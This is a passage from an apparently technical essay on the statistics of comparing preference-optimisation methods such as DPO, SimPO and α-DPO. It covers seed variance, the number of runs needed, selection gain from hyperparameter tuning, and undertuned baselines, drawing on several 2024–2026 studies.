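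The same overlap also sets a minimum for σ. When D is 0.048, answers and verdicts add 0.096 to the variance of each model's score on a prompt, so the scores of equally good runs would still have a standard deviation of √(0.096/805), or 1.1 points. On AlpacaEval 2 with one sampled answer per prompt, σ therefore probably can't be as low as 0.6, however stable the training is. Sampling four answers per prompt would halve the minimum to 0.55 points, and generating more answers usually takes much less compute than training more models.

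### Measured spreads in preference optimisation

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 chat models of several sizes on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Li then measured their accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. After discovering that setting a seed had no effect in the first runs, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five methods, using three seeds for each, and also ran DPO twice on the 3-billion-parameter model.

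Li reports standard deviations for DPO of 0.61 points at 1.5B and 2.01 at 3B. Both are too low as estimates of the standard deviation across seeds. They match the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, n. That formula gives low estimates because it measures deviations from the mean of the same few runs, which lies closer to those runs than the true mean does. The sample formula corrects for this by dividing by n − 1, which raises the standard deviation by 22% for three runs and 41% for two.

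| Method and model size | Scores by seed (%) | Printed | Sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.5B | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| IPO, 1.5B | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KTO, 1.5B | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| SimPO, 1.5B | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1.5B | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 3B | 16.45, 12.43 | 2.01 | 2.84 |

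To test a gain of 1.3 points, the correction raises the number of runs needed per method from 4 to 6 at 1.5B and from 38 to 75 at 3B. These counts exclude the extra run for small samples.

Even the corrected values are very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for DPO's seed standard deviation at 1.5B is 0.4 to 4.7 points. Li suggests that training may become less stable as models grow, since the spread is larger at 3B, but two runs can't establish that. The 3B scores depend heavily on format. The untrained 3B model was marked correct on 63% of the problems when the scoring program accepted an answer anywhere in the text, but on 11% when it accepted only the expected format. Li's accuracies use the strict rule, so some of the four-point gap between the two DPO runs may come from differences in how often each model followed the format.

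If IPO, KTO, SimPO and DPO have about the same seed standard deviation at 1.5B, we can estimate it more precisely by pooling their twelve runs and measuring each score's deviation from its own method's mean. The pooled estimate is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.0. The four separate estimates differ widely, which isn't unusual when each is based on only three runs. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, detecting a gain of 1.3 points would take 24 runs per method, with a range of 11 to 86 across the interval.

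Li also reports a spread of 2.27 points for DPO across five seeds, in a comparison of 20 loss functions, but the seed may not have caused it. For 12 of the 20, possibly including DPO, the final training loss was identical to the last digit under all five seeds, which suggests that the seed never affected their training. Their accuracies still varied, so something else must have caused that variation.

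None of these preference optimisation runs concerns chat. Each GSM8K problem has one right answer, and Li used greedy decoding, so sampling added no noise to the scores. AlpacaEval 2 has fewer prompts, and its scores depend on sampled answers and a judge, so the same variation between training runs would probably produce a larger σ there.

### Runs that ignored their seed

The losses are identical because a fault in Li's software gave every run the same training examples in the same order. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the examples and divides them among the processors, has its own seed. This seed is 0 by default, and Li's framework never passed the sampler the training seed. The runs also started from the same weights, and nothing else in the training was random, so every run produced the same model.

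DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds because a fault had made the runs repeat one result. A reader could easily have concluded that the method had no seed variation. Once Li had fixed the fault, all three DPO runs scored lower, with a mean of 49.08%. SimPO's first runs had also repeated one result, 43.44%, which was higher than any of its three reruns.

Some of the affected results still appear in Li's main table with an error of ±0.0, including SimPO's 85.82% and DPO's 83.85% at 7B. Each comes from two runs that are effectively a single run, so SimPO's two-point lead at that size has the same weakness as the gain in the running example.

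A team can check for the fault before it spends much compute:

- Start two short runs with different seeds and print the identifiers of the examples in the first few batches. They should differ.
- Compare the training losses of the two runs at full precision. Losses that agree to the last digit mean that the seed has changed nothing.
- Compare a checksum of the final weights.

Benchmark scores are a weaker check. They can differ even when the data order never changed, because of random LoRA starting values or sampled test answers. Two different models can also get the same score by chance, as DPO and supervised fine-tuning did in Li's study, where both reached 33.97% at 0.5B. A reader with only the published paper can still treat a spread of 0.0, or scores that agree to two decimals across seeds, as a warning.

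### Measured spreads in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by the resulting accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions. When they then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

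The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They put the sampling error of their benchmark at ±3.4 points and call the training variation roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the seed standard deviation of 4.4 points is about two and a half times that.

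Using the same formula at 90% power, they calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They estimate the standard deviation at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. At 80% power, detecting a gain of 1.3 points would take 180 runs per method if the standard deviation is 4.4, but anywhere from about 50 to about 7,000 across that interval. The interval is so wide because the estimate comes from three runs, which were enough to show that single-run differences were unreliable but too few to plan a precise experiment.

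The three scores don't look like draws from a normal distribution, which the formula assumes. Two are close together, and the third comes from a run that collapsed. That run failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic fell by about 20 points. The judge in AlpacaEval 2 doesn't check for an answer line, so this kind of failure might lower the score less there. But if a method collapses in one run out of three, its users would want to know that as well as the average.

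The highest estimate comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution of a maths problem. In a chapter on the "variance budget" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) puts the seed standard deviation at about 5 points and calculates that gains of 5, 3 and 2 points need 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method. The formula gives 15.7, 43.6 and about 98, so these figures are right to within one run. For a gain of 1.3 points, it gives about 232 seeds per method.

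One caption in the chapter wrongly describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds. The table under it correctly lists that case as only "suggestive" and gives 16 as the number of seeds needed. With a σ of 5 and three runs per method, a test can reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more.

Verma also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the error from a limited number of test questions, as the standard deviation in the formula. The same caution applies to Wang's SWE-bench experiment, where averaging over five consecutive checkpoints separated two training runs much more clearly. Averaging reduces the noise within each run, but each side of the comparison is still a single run.

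| Study | Kind of training | Runs | Seed standard deviation (points) | Runs per method for a gain of 1.3, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, DPO at 1.5B | preference optimisation | 3 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Li, four methods pooled, 1.5B | preference optimisation | 12 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Li, DPO at 3B | preference optimisation | 2 | 2.84 | 75 |
| Li, 1.5B | supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 | 180 |
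| Verma | reinforcement learning | not stated | about 5 | 232 |

For the running example, the pooled value of 1.6 points is the most relevant because it comes from preference optimisation and is based on the most runs. The larger values come from other kinds of training or from tests where format had a strong effect. None of the six values measures the spread in win rates scored by a judge, so a team that reports AlpacaEval 2 should measure that spread itself.

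### Small gains that hold across seeds

Some teams can still demonstrate a gain of one or two points with a reasonable number of runs, because σ depends on how a team trains and tests. Verma reports one setup in which training with 4-bit weights had about a third of the σ of the standard 16-bit version. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so it fell from 56 seeds to about 7.

Matched seeds are another way to save runs. The team trains both methods with seed 0, then both with seed 1, and so on, and takes the difference within each pair. If a data order that helps one method tends to help the other as well, the subtraction removes part of the luck, as it does in a paired comparison over prompts. With a correlation r between matched runs, the differences have a standard deviation σ_d, and the number of pairs is

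$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad \sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With r = 0 this is the earlier formula, and with r = 0.5 it requires half as many runs. DPO and a variant of it are good candidates for matching, because both can train on the same pairs in the same order from the same starting model. In reinforcement learning, the two runs soon generate and train on different answers, so a shared seed may help less.

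In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a small gain that varied little between training runs. Their method, VEPO, adds one term and one coefficient to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained models with both methods, using three matched seeds, and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 32 answers per problem. VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points at 1.5B parameters, and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points at 7B.

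The mean gain is 2.2 points at both sizes. A t-test on three pairs gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.6 at 1.5B and 1.5 to 2.9 at 7B. These intervals are narrow because the differences vary so little, so three pairs would probably have been enough to detect a true gain of 1.3 points too. Fu and colleagues claim only that the result is repeatable, without strong statistical significance across seeds. Their caution is reasonable, since the t-test assumes normally distributed differences and three are too few to check this. A sign test doesn't need that assumption, and it gives a 1 in 64 probability that all six comparisons would favour VEPO by chance.

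The small differences don't show whether matching helped or the seed had little effect on this average. In either case, testing on 32 answers per problem and six benchmarks must have removed much of the sampling noise. Fu and colleagues also chose VEPO's coefficient by searching over several values on held-out problems, and repeating the final configuration can't show how much of the gain came from that extra tuning.

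A contrasting case is QLPO, a change to GRPO intended to shorten answers (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *QLPO*, 2026). It samples twice as many answers as it needs and keeps mostly the short correct ones and the long incorrect ones. A new hyperparameter sets how strong this preference is. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained each method with three seeds on two models and averaged accuracy and length over five benchmarks.

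| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, QLPO | Length in tokens, GRPO | Length in tokens, QLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 9,256 ± 1,076 | 6,753 ± 830 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 43.4 ± 0.6 | 2,095 ± 245 | 1,071 ± 182 |

The accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than the standard deviations across seeds, and each is about 0.8 standard errors. Confirming gains of that size would take around 36 runs per method on the first model and 42 on the second. The cuts in answer length are 3.2 and 5.8 standard errors, so three runs were enough to establish them. Chen and colleagues likewise present shorter answers, not higher accuracy, as the benefit.

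QLPO's accuracy spreads of 0.4 to 0.7 points also suggest that small gains can sometimes be detected. With spreads that small, three to five runs per method would be enough to detect a gain of 1.3 points, or up to six with the correction for small samples. The spreads are probably low partly because the evaluation averaged five benchmarks, with at least three answers to each question.

The team in the running example could begin by training its tuned DPO configuration a few more times. Repeating some of the five variant configurations too, and pooling the spreads as with Li's four methods, would give a better estimate of σ than repeating DPO alone. For the final comparison, the team should train both methods with fresh, matched seeds. It should exclude the variant's original run, because it picked that run for its high score.

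If σ is 1.5 points and matching gives no benefit, the comparison takes 22 runs per method, or 44 in all. Li's DPO runs took 20 minutes on one H100 at 1.5B and about six hours at 7B with LoRA. At those speeds, 44 runs would take about 15 GPU-hours for the small model and 264 for the larger one. At Li's price of about $3 an hour, that comes to about $45 for the small model and $800 for the larger one, before the cost of the judge. If the team can afford only three runs per method and again finds a gain of 1.3 points, it should also report the 95% interval, which is about 3.4 points either way at this σ.

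## Separating the method's gain from the gain of extra tuning

Fresh seeds can show that the variant's best configuration beats DPO's best configuration, but not why. The team in the running example trained the variant at five values of its new hyperparameter and reported the highest score. Five more attempts at DPO, with other learning rates or values of β, would probably have raised DPO's score too. Part of that rise would be real, because some settings train better models. The rest would be selection gain, the rise that comes from picking the best of several noisy results. Selection gain alone can add about 1.4 points here, slightly more than the whole gain the team reports.

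### The best of five equally good settings

Suppose all five values of the new hyperparameter are equally good, with a true win rate μ. The measured score of configuration i is

$$\text{score}_i = \mu + c + \sigma_u z_i$$

The term c is noise that all configurations share, for instance because the 805 prompts happen to be easy. It moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which configuration wins. The size of the noise that each configuration has to itself is σ_u, and z_i is a draw from the standard normal distribution. On average, the best of k scores lies above a single score by

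$$\text{selection gain} = \sigma_u\, m_k, \qquad m_k = \int z\; k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The chance that all k draws lie below z is Φ(z)^k, and its derivative is the density inside the integral.

The paired standard error of 1.73 points combines the unshared noise of two models, so σ_u is 1.73/√2, or 1.22 points. Multiplying by m_5 = 1.16 gives the 1.4 points. The last column of the table also includes variation between training runs. With a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs had a standard error of 2.3 points, so σ_u is about 1.6 points.

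| Settings tried (k) | Expected maximum (m_k) | Selection gain, σ_u = 1.22 | Selection gain, σ_u = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The first few attempts matter most. Going from one setting to five adds 1.4 points, while going from 12 to 24 adds only 0.4.

If the variant is no better than DPO at any of its five hyperparameter values, the team has six equally good models, and one of the variant's five will score highest five times out of six. The variant's best score will beat DPO's by 1.3 points or more about 53% of the time, compared with 23% if the team tries only one value.

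The Bonferroni correction accounts for the extra attempts by dividing the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the variant's best score has to lead by 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 4.5 points instead of 3.4. Li, who compared 19 variants with DPO, applied the same correction and required a p-value below 0.0026.

These figures assume that DPO's 40.0% includes no selection gain, for example because the team chose β on other prompts. If the team picked the best of three values of β on the same 805 prompts, DPO's score includes about 1.0 point of selection gain, and the variant's advantage from extra tuning falls to 0.4 points. If the team had tried all five values of the new hyperparameter with each of the three values of β, the variant would have had 15 attempts and an advantage of 1.1 points.

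### When the settings are correlated or unequal

The calculation assumes that the unshared noise is roughly normal, equally large for every setting and independent between settings. A score averaged over 805 prompts is close enough to normal, but the other two assumptions are less certain.

Neighbouring values of a hyperparameter often train similar models, which win and lose on many of the same prompts. If the five scores have a correlation ρ with one another, the unshared noise is

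$$\sigma_u = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{N}}$$

A correlation of 0.3 gives a selection gain of 1.7 points for the best of five, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 1.3. The correlation may not go much above 0.6 when the models sample their answers. If sampling adds as much noise as Wang found on MATH500, even five copies of the same model would have a correlation of only 0.6. A team could then gain 1.3 points without any training by scoring one model five times and reporting the best result. Greedy decoding removes most of this noise, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces it.

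When noise differs between settings, tuning favours the unstable ones. If one of the five values makes training erratic, its score is more likely than the others to be either the best or the worst, and the team reports only the best.

### Selection gain and the real benefit of tuning

Usually the settings aren't equally good, and trying several of them really does lead to a better model. Let τ be the standard deviation of the settings' true scores. If these are also roughly normal, the best measured score lies above the average setting by

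$$m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma_u^2}, \qquad \text{of which the share } \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_u^2} \text{ is real}$$

The remainder is selection gain and won't recur when new training runs are tested on new prompts. The table shows the split in points for the best of five, with σ_u = 1.22.

| True spread between settings (τ) | Lead of the best score over the average | Real benefit | Selection gain |
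|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

So selection gain matters most for hyperparameters that have little effect. A reader can estimate τ if the paper reports a score for every value tried, but not from the single score in the team's abstract. If five settings were equally good and the best scored 41.3%, the five scores would typically be about 38.5%, 39.3%, 39.9%, 40.5% and 41.3%. Their standard deviation is 1.1 points, no more than noise alone would produce, and their average is almost the same as DPO's 40.0%.

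Tuning can improve the variant without necessarily giving it an advantage over DPO, because tuning improves DPO too. The method's own gain is the difference that remains when both are tuned equally thoroughly.

### Four remedies, in the order a team would apply them

The team should first choose the hyperparameter on separate prompts. It could hold back several hundred UltraFeedback prompts from training, have the judge compare all five models on them, and run AlpacaEval 2 only on the winner. Luck in the selection then doesn't inflate the reported score, even if the selection set is small. A smaller set does make the choice worse. With τ = 1, choosing on 805 prompts gives a real gain of 0.7 points over the average setting, and choosing on 200 still gives 0.4. Splitting AlpacaEval 2 in half is less attractive because it raises the paired standard error of the reported difference from 1.73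 to 2.45 points.

Next, both methods should get the same number of trials. If the team tries five values of the variant's new hyperparameter, it can try five combinations of β and learning rate for DPO. Selection gains of equal size then cancel on average, even without separate prompts for tuning, and DPO also gets the real benefit of tuning. An equal budget also makes the comparison reflect the difficulty of tuning an extra hyperparameter, because 24 trials cover about five values each of two hyperparameters but only about three each of three.

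If one method needs more compute per trial, both methods should get the same total compute. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose training a model with DPO or SimPO, then training the original model again with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. Since this takes two rounds of training, they also tested ordinary DPO with two passes through the data. On their Llama-3.2-3B Base model, the second pass reduced Pre-DPO's length-controlled lead over DPO from 2.0 points to 1.5. On the Instruct model, the second pass made DPO slightly worse, so the lead grew. This check equalises the amount of training but doesn't control for the number of settings tried.

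After choosing the two winners, the team should retrain both with new seeds. Testing on new prompts removes the luck that came from the original prompts and sampled answers, but a training run that happened to turn out well will score well on any prompts. With a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points and Wang's ratio of prompt to sampling noise, about 0.8 points of the 1.9-point selection gain would remain after a change of prompts. Retraining removes the remaining 0.8 points, and the seed-count formula gives how many runs this takes.

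Finally, the team can plot the expected best score against the tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Show Your Work*. Sort the scores of B configurations from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_B. Someone who tries n of them at random can expect a best score of

$$E_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\; s_i$$

The fraction is the chance that sᵢ is the highest of the n scores. For the five scores above, the curve rises from 39.9% for one trial to 40.6% for two, 40.9% for three, 41.1% for four and 41.3% for five.

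Two such curves can cross. In one example from *Show Your Work*, logistic regression classified film reviews better than a neural network when the budget was below about ten settings, and the network was better with more. A claim that either method is better is incomplete without the budget.

The formula doesn't remove selection gain. If the five settings were equally good, the whole rise from 39.9% to 41.3% would be noise. To avoid this, the team needs to score each configuration on two sets of prompts, one for selection and one for reporting. It then repeatedly draws n configurations, picks the one with the best selection score, and averages the winners' reporting scores. If the settings are equally good, this average stays flat as n grows, apart from noise.

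### The same problem in older fields

Language modelling researchers faced this problem before preference optimisation existed. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran large automated hyperparameter searches for several recurrent networks, the kind of language model used before transformers. After this tuning, the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed newer architectures that had been reported to beat it.

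Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result for image generation in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They compared versions of the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images by trying to fool another. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. They concluded that bigger searches could explain improvements that earlier papers had credited to new algorithms.

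Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that papers in this field often compared a new loss on a stronger network with an old loss on a weaker one, and chose training settings using test results. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every loss and tuned on data separate from the test set, more than a decade of new losses brought only marginal gains.

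These results show that many papers can report small gains from new losses even when most of the progress comes from tuning. The number of papers that beat DPO is therefore weak evidence that any one of their losses is better, though some new losses may still help.

### Undertuned and copied baselines

Meng and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier research on preference optimisation may have underestimated how much tuning matters, and may therefore have reported baselines below their best. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the warning in nearly the same words. Neither paper measures how far the earlier baselines fell short.

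In a later search, Pan and colleagues fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They then tried four more learning rates with the two best settings of each, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. For both of their Base models, the best β for DPO was 0.005, which is below the minimum of 0.01 in the searches by Meng and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Those searches were for other models, whose best β may well lie within the range tried. But 0.005 was also the lowest value that Pan and colleagues tried, so even their DPO baseline may have had room to improve.

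Chen, Liu and colleagues tested a variant very similar in design to the running example. It adds a term, BCR, that penalises a fall in the preferred answer's log-probability only when the fall exceeds δ, and they tried five values of δ. With their best training data and Mixtral, an open model, as the judge, a Llama-3.1-8B model had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 74.4% with BCR, compared with 73.1% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored 1.2 points lower than with DPO, and on Mistral-7B, BCR scored slightly below DPO on both benchmarks.

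The BCR paper lists two values of β for DPO, and the same two combined with five values of δ for the variant. If the winners were picked by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, the best of ten equally good settings would beat the best of two by about 1.1 points through selection alone. The paper says that BCR doesn't significantly improve the win rate, and recommends it because the model reaches the same level with a smaller fall in the preferred answers' probability.

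Their search was also limited to learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.000008, while Meng, Pan, Wu and their colleagues tried none above 0.000001. If DPO trains best below 0.000001, as it did in three of Pan and colleagues' four setups, both the baseline and the variant perform worse than they could.

Some papers don't tune the baseline. They copy its score from an earlier publication, as Liao and colleagues appear to have done, or score a model that others have released, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did for three of their Mistral results. A copied baseline has only the tuning its original team gave it, and the new team can't extend the search. Its score may also come from an older judge or older software. The bias can go either way, since a copied score may include a selection gain of its own. A published baseline isn't necessarily strong, so a reader should check who tuned it and how many settings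 they tried.

### Equal at the peak, different across the grid

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, object to the common practice of comparing a tuned variant with a baseline at default settings. They add that even comparing the best results of two tuned methods is of little use to practitioners, because few can run a search large enough to find the best settings. They therefore looked at the whole range of results from a search.

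They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length. They tried five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and two training lengths. The training pairs came from one safety dataset and the test prompts from another. A reward model scored the answers. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours in total.

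The best models from the three methods scored within 0.05 of one another on the reward model's scale, on which DPO scored 1.6. The best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. The methods differed more when Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at the 75th percentile of each search, which a less thorough team might end up with. DPO then won only 44.3% of prompts against SimPO. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the starting model.

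Methods described as "nearly equal" can still differ by more than 1.3 points. SimPO's peak win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was about 3% higher than DPO's 77.1%, a gap of roughly 2.4 points. Some of that gap may come from picking the best result out of more settings, since SimPO had almost five times as many settings of its loss.

The finding also weakens the idea that an extra hyperparameter always makes a method harder to use. SimPO has one more than DPO, yet a randomly chosen SimPO setting did better than a randomly chosen DPO setting, so Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO. But the comparison depends heavily on which values are in the grid. Ahrabian and colleagues included β = 0.3 and 0.5 for DPO and found that it did better with lower values, whereas Wu and colleagues tried nothing above 0.1. Without 0.3 and 0.5, DPO's typical result would have looked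 better, though its results also varied more from run to run at low β.

The next table shows how unequal the searches in these four papers were. The last column gives the advantage that selection alone would provide on AlpacaEval 2 if all settings were equally good, the team chose by benchmark score, and σ_u were 1.22 points. This column leaves out learning rates.

| Paper | DPO settings | Settings of the other method | Head start over DPO (points) |
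|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 7 | 12 (SimPO) | 0.3 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 5 | 24 (SimPO) | 1.0 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | 2 | 10 (DPO with BCR) | 1.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 24 (α-DPO) | 1.3 |

Trying 12 settings for the new method and 7 for DPO gives the new method little advantage. But if DPO gets only two or three settings, the new method's extra tuning can account for all of a typical small gain.

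### α-DPO against SimPO

The α-DPO paper shows how much of this a reader can check. α-DPO adds α to SimPO's β and γ, and Wu and colleagues report results for four setups. The table gives α-DPO's lead over SimPO in points and the settings they chose. The v0.2 setup starts from the same Llama model but uses preference pairs ranked by a newer reward model.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, raw | α | γ |
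|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct v0.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The average length-controlled lead is 2.25 points, although the paper's text reports 3. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rise by only 0.8 points on average.

Wu and colleagues say that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, and they reran SimPO instead of copying its scores. They tried α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. In the printed search ranges, SimPO and α-DPO each have 24 settings, with the same four learning rates. The amount of tuning therefore seems equal, and the gains from picking the best setting should roughly cancel.

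But the printed ranges can't be the whole search. They list γ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for α-DPO, and none of the four reported models uses any of these values. SimPO's range for β ends at 8, while two of the α-DPO models use 10, so it is unclear whether SimPO was also tried at 10. This matters because the older hyperparameters can affect results more than α does. When Wu and colleagues set γ to zero in the v0.2 setup, α-DPO's length-controlled win rate fell by 7.5 points, more than twice its lead over SimPO.

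They also don't mention separate prompts for choosing the settings. Their plots of the effect of α use the same two benchmarks as the main results. In the main comparison, a larger α keeps raising the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, while the style-controlled score on Arena-Hard rises and then falls. They acknowledge that the two benchmarks need different settings but don't say how they chose one α per model.

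If the tuning budgets were equal, the evidence for α-DPO is fairly good. Pooling the four leads, with length-controlled scores treated as raw win rates, gives a z-score of 2.6, or 2.1 if the tests have a correlation of 0.2 because they share prompts. But if SimPO's settings were fixed in advance and α was chosen from four values by its AlpacaEval 2 score, selection would account for about 1.2 points of each lead, and the pooled z-score would drop from 2.6 to 1.2. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which case applies.

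A second comparison supports the method. Without length normalisation, α-DPO again leads SimPO in all four setups, by 1.5 to 2.0 points on the length-controlled score. The same table also shows how much a baseline's score can vary. It gives plain DPO a raw win rate of 53.3% in the v0.2 setup, while the main results table gives 50.8%. α-DPO's 51.1% falls between the two, so whether it beats DPO depends on which figure is used.

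A modest experiment could settle much of the question. A team could fix α in advance at 0.05, the default Wu and colleagues recommend, and use held-out prompts to choose β and γ for each method from the same list of values. It could then retrain each method at its best settings, using the same seeds for both. Any remaining lead would come from α-DPO's changing margin rather than from the search for α.

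## What controlled comparisons of DPO and its variants have found

Several controlled comparisons cover DPO and its variants. In each, one team trains many methods on the same data with the same software and reports all the results, so readers can judge how fairly the baseline was treated more easily than they can from the α-DPO paper. The comparisons found some differences of four points or more, but many of these shrank or reversed with another model or task. None was precise enough to confirm or rule out a gain of 1 to 1.5 points.

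### Twenty methods on grade-school mathematics

Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. The data, optimiser and learning rate were the same throughout, so only the loss differed. Li compared each variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and required a p-value below 0.0026 to correct for making 19 comparisons.

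The table shows eight of the variants. The 95% intervals are calculated from Li's means and standard deviations and are not corrected for the number of tests.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | +0.8 to +6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | −0.2 to +5.4 | 0.061 |
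| GPO | 51.0 | +1.2 | −2.2 to +4.6 | 0.44 |
| RobustDPO | 50.9 | +1.1 | −2.1 to +4.3 | 0.44 |
| CDPO | 50.7 | +1.0 | −2.1 to +4.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants scored above DPO and eight below. Only SimPO's difference from DPO was statistically significant at the corrected threshold, and SimPO scored lower. No family of methods did consistently well. ORPO, AlphaPO and SimPO all work without a reference model, but ORPO ranked first, AlphaPO second to last and SimPO last.

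Li concludes that changing the loss function gains about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. That figure fits the first runs at this size, in which DPO, IPO and KTO scored within 1.2 points of one another. After Li fixed the seed fault, the best and worst of the three were 3.2 points apart.

### The smallest gain five runs can detect

Li states that five runs per method give 80% power to detect gains of 1.0 point or more, and equates such a gain with a Cohen's d of at least 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the runs. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so a gain of 1.0 point gives a d of only 0.44, and a d of 0.8 requires a gain of 1.8 points.

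Five runs are too few to detect even 1.8 points reliably. With n runs per method, a true difference of d is equal to

$$\lambda = d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

standard errors, or 1.58d when n is 5. At the usual 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 2.31 standard errors. To pass that threshold four times out of five, λ has to be about 3.2, which requires a d of 2.0. The correction for 19 tests raises the threshold to 4.30 standard errors and the required d to 3.4. The next table converts these values to points, assuming that the variant varies as much as DPO.

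| Significance level | Smallest detectable d | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Chance of detecting a true gain of 1.3 points | Runs per method needed for a gain of 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 13% | 49 |
| 0.0026 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 1% | 93 |

For an effect size of d = 0.8, Li's design has a power of about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. Reaching 80% power without the correction would take 26 runs per method.

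Li's study therefore can't exclude gains of 1 to 1.5 points for most of the variants. GPO, RobustDPO and CDPO had measured gains of about that size, and the data are compatible with effects from a loss of two points to a gain of four. To show that a variant is within 1.5 points of DPO, Li would need a 90% interval entirely between −1.5 and +1.5. For two methods as variable as DPO, the interval extends 2.7 points either way, so even identical averages wouldn't show this. The 95% intervals exclude a gain of 1 point only for SimPO, AlphaPO and a variant that Li lists as RDPO.

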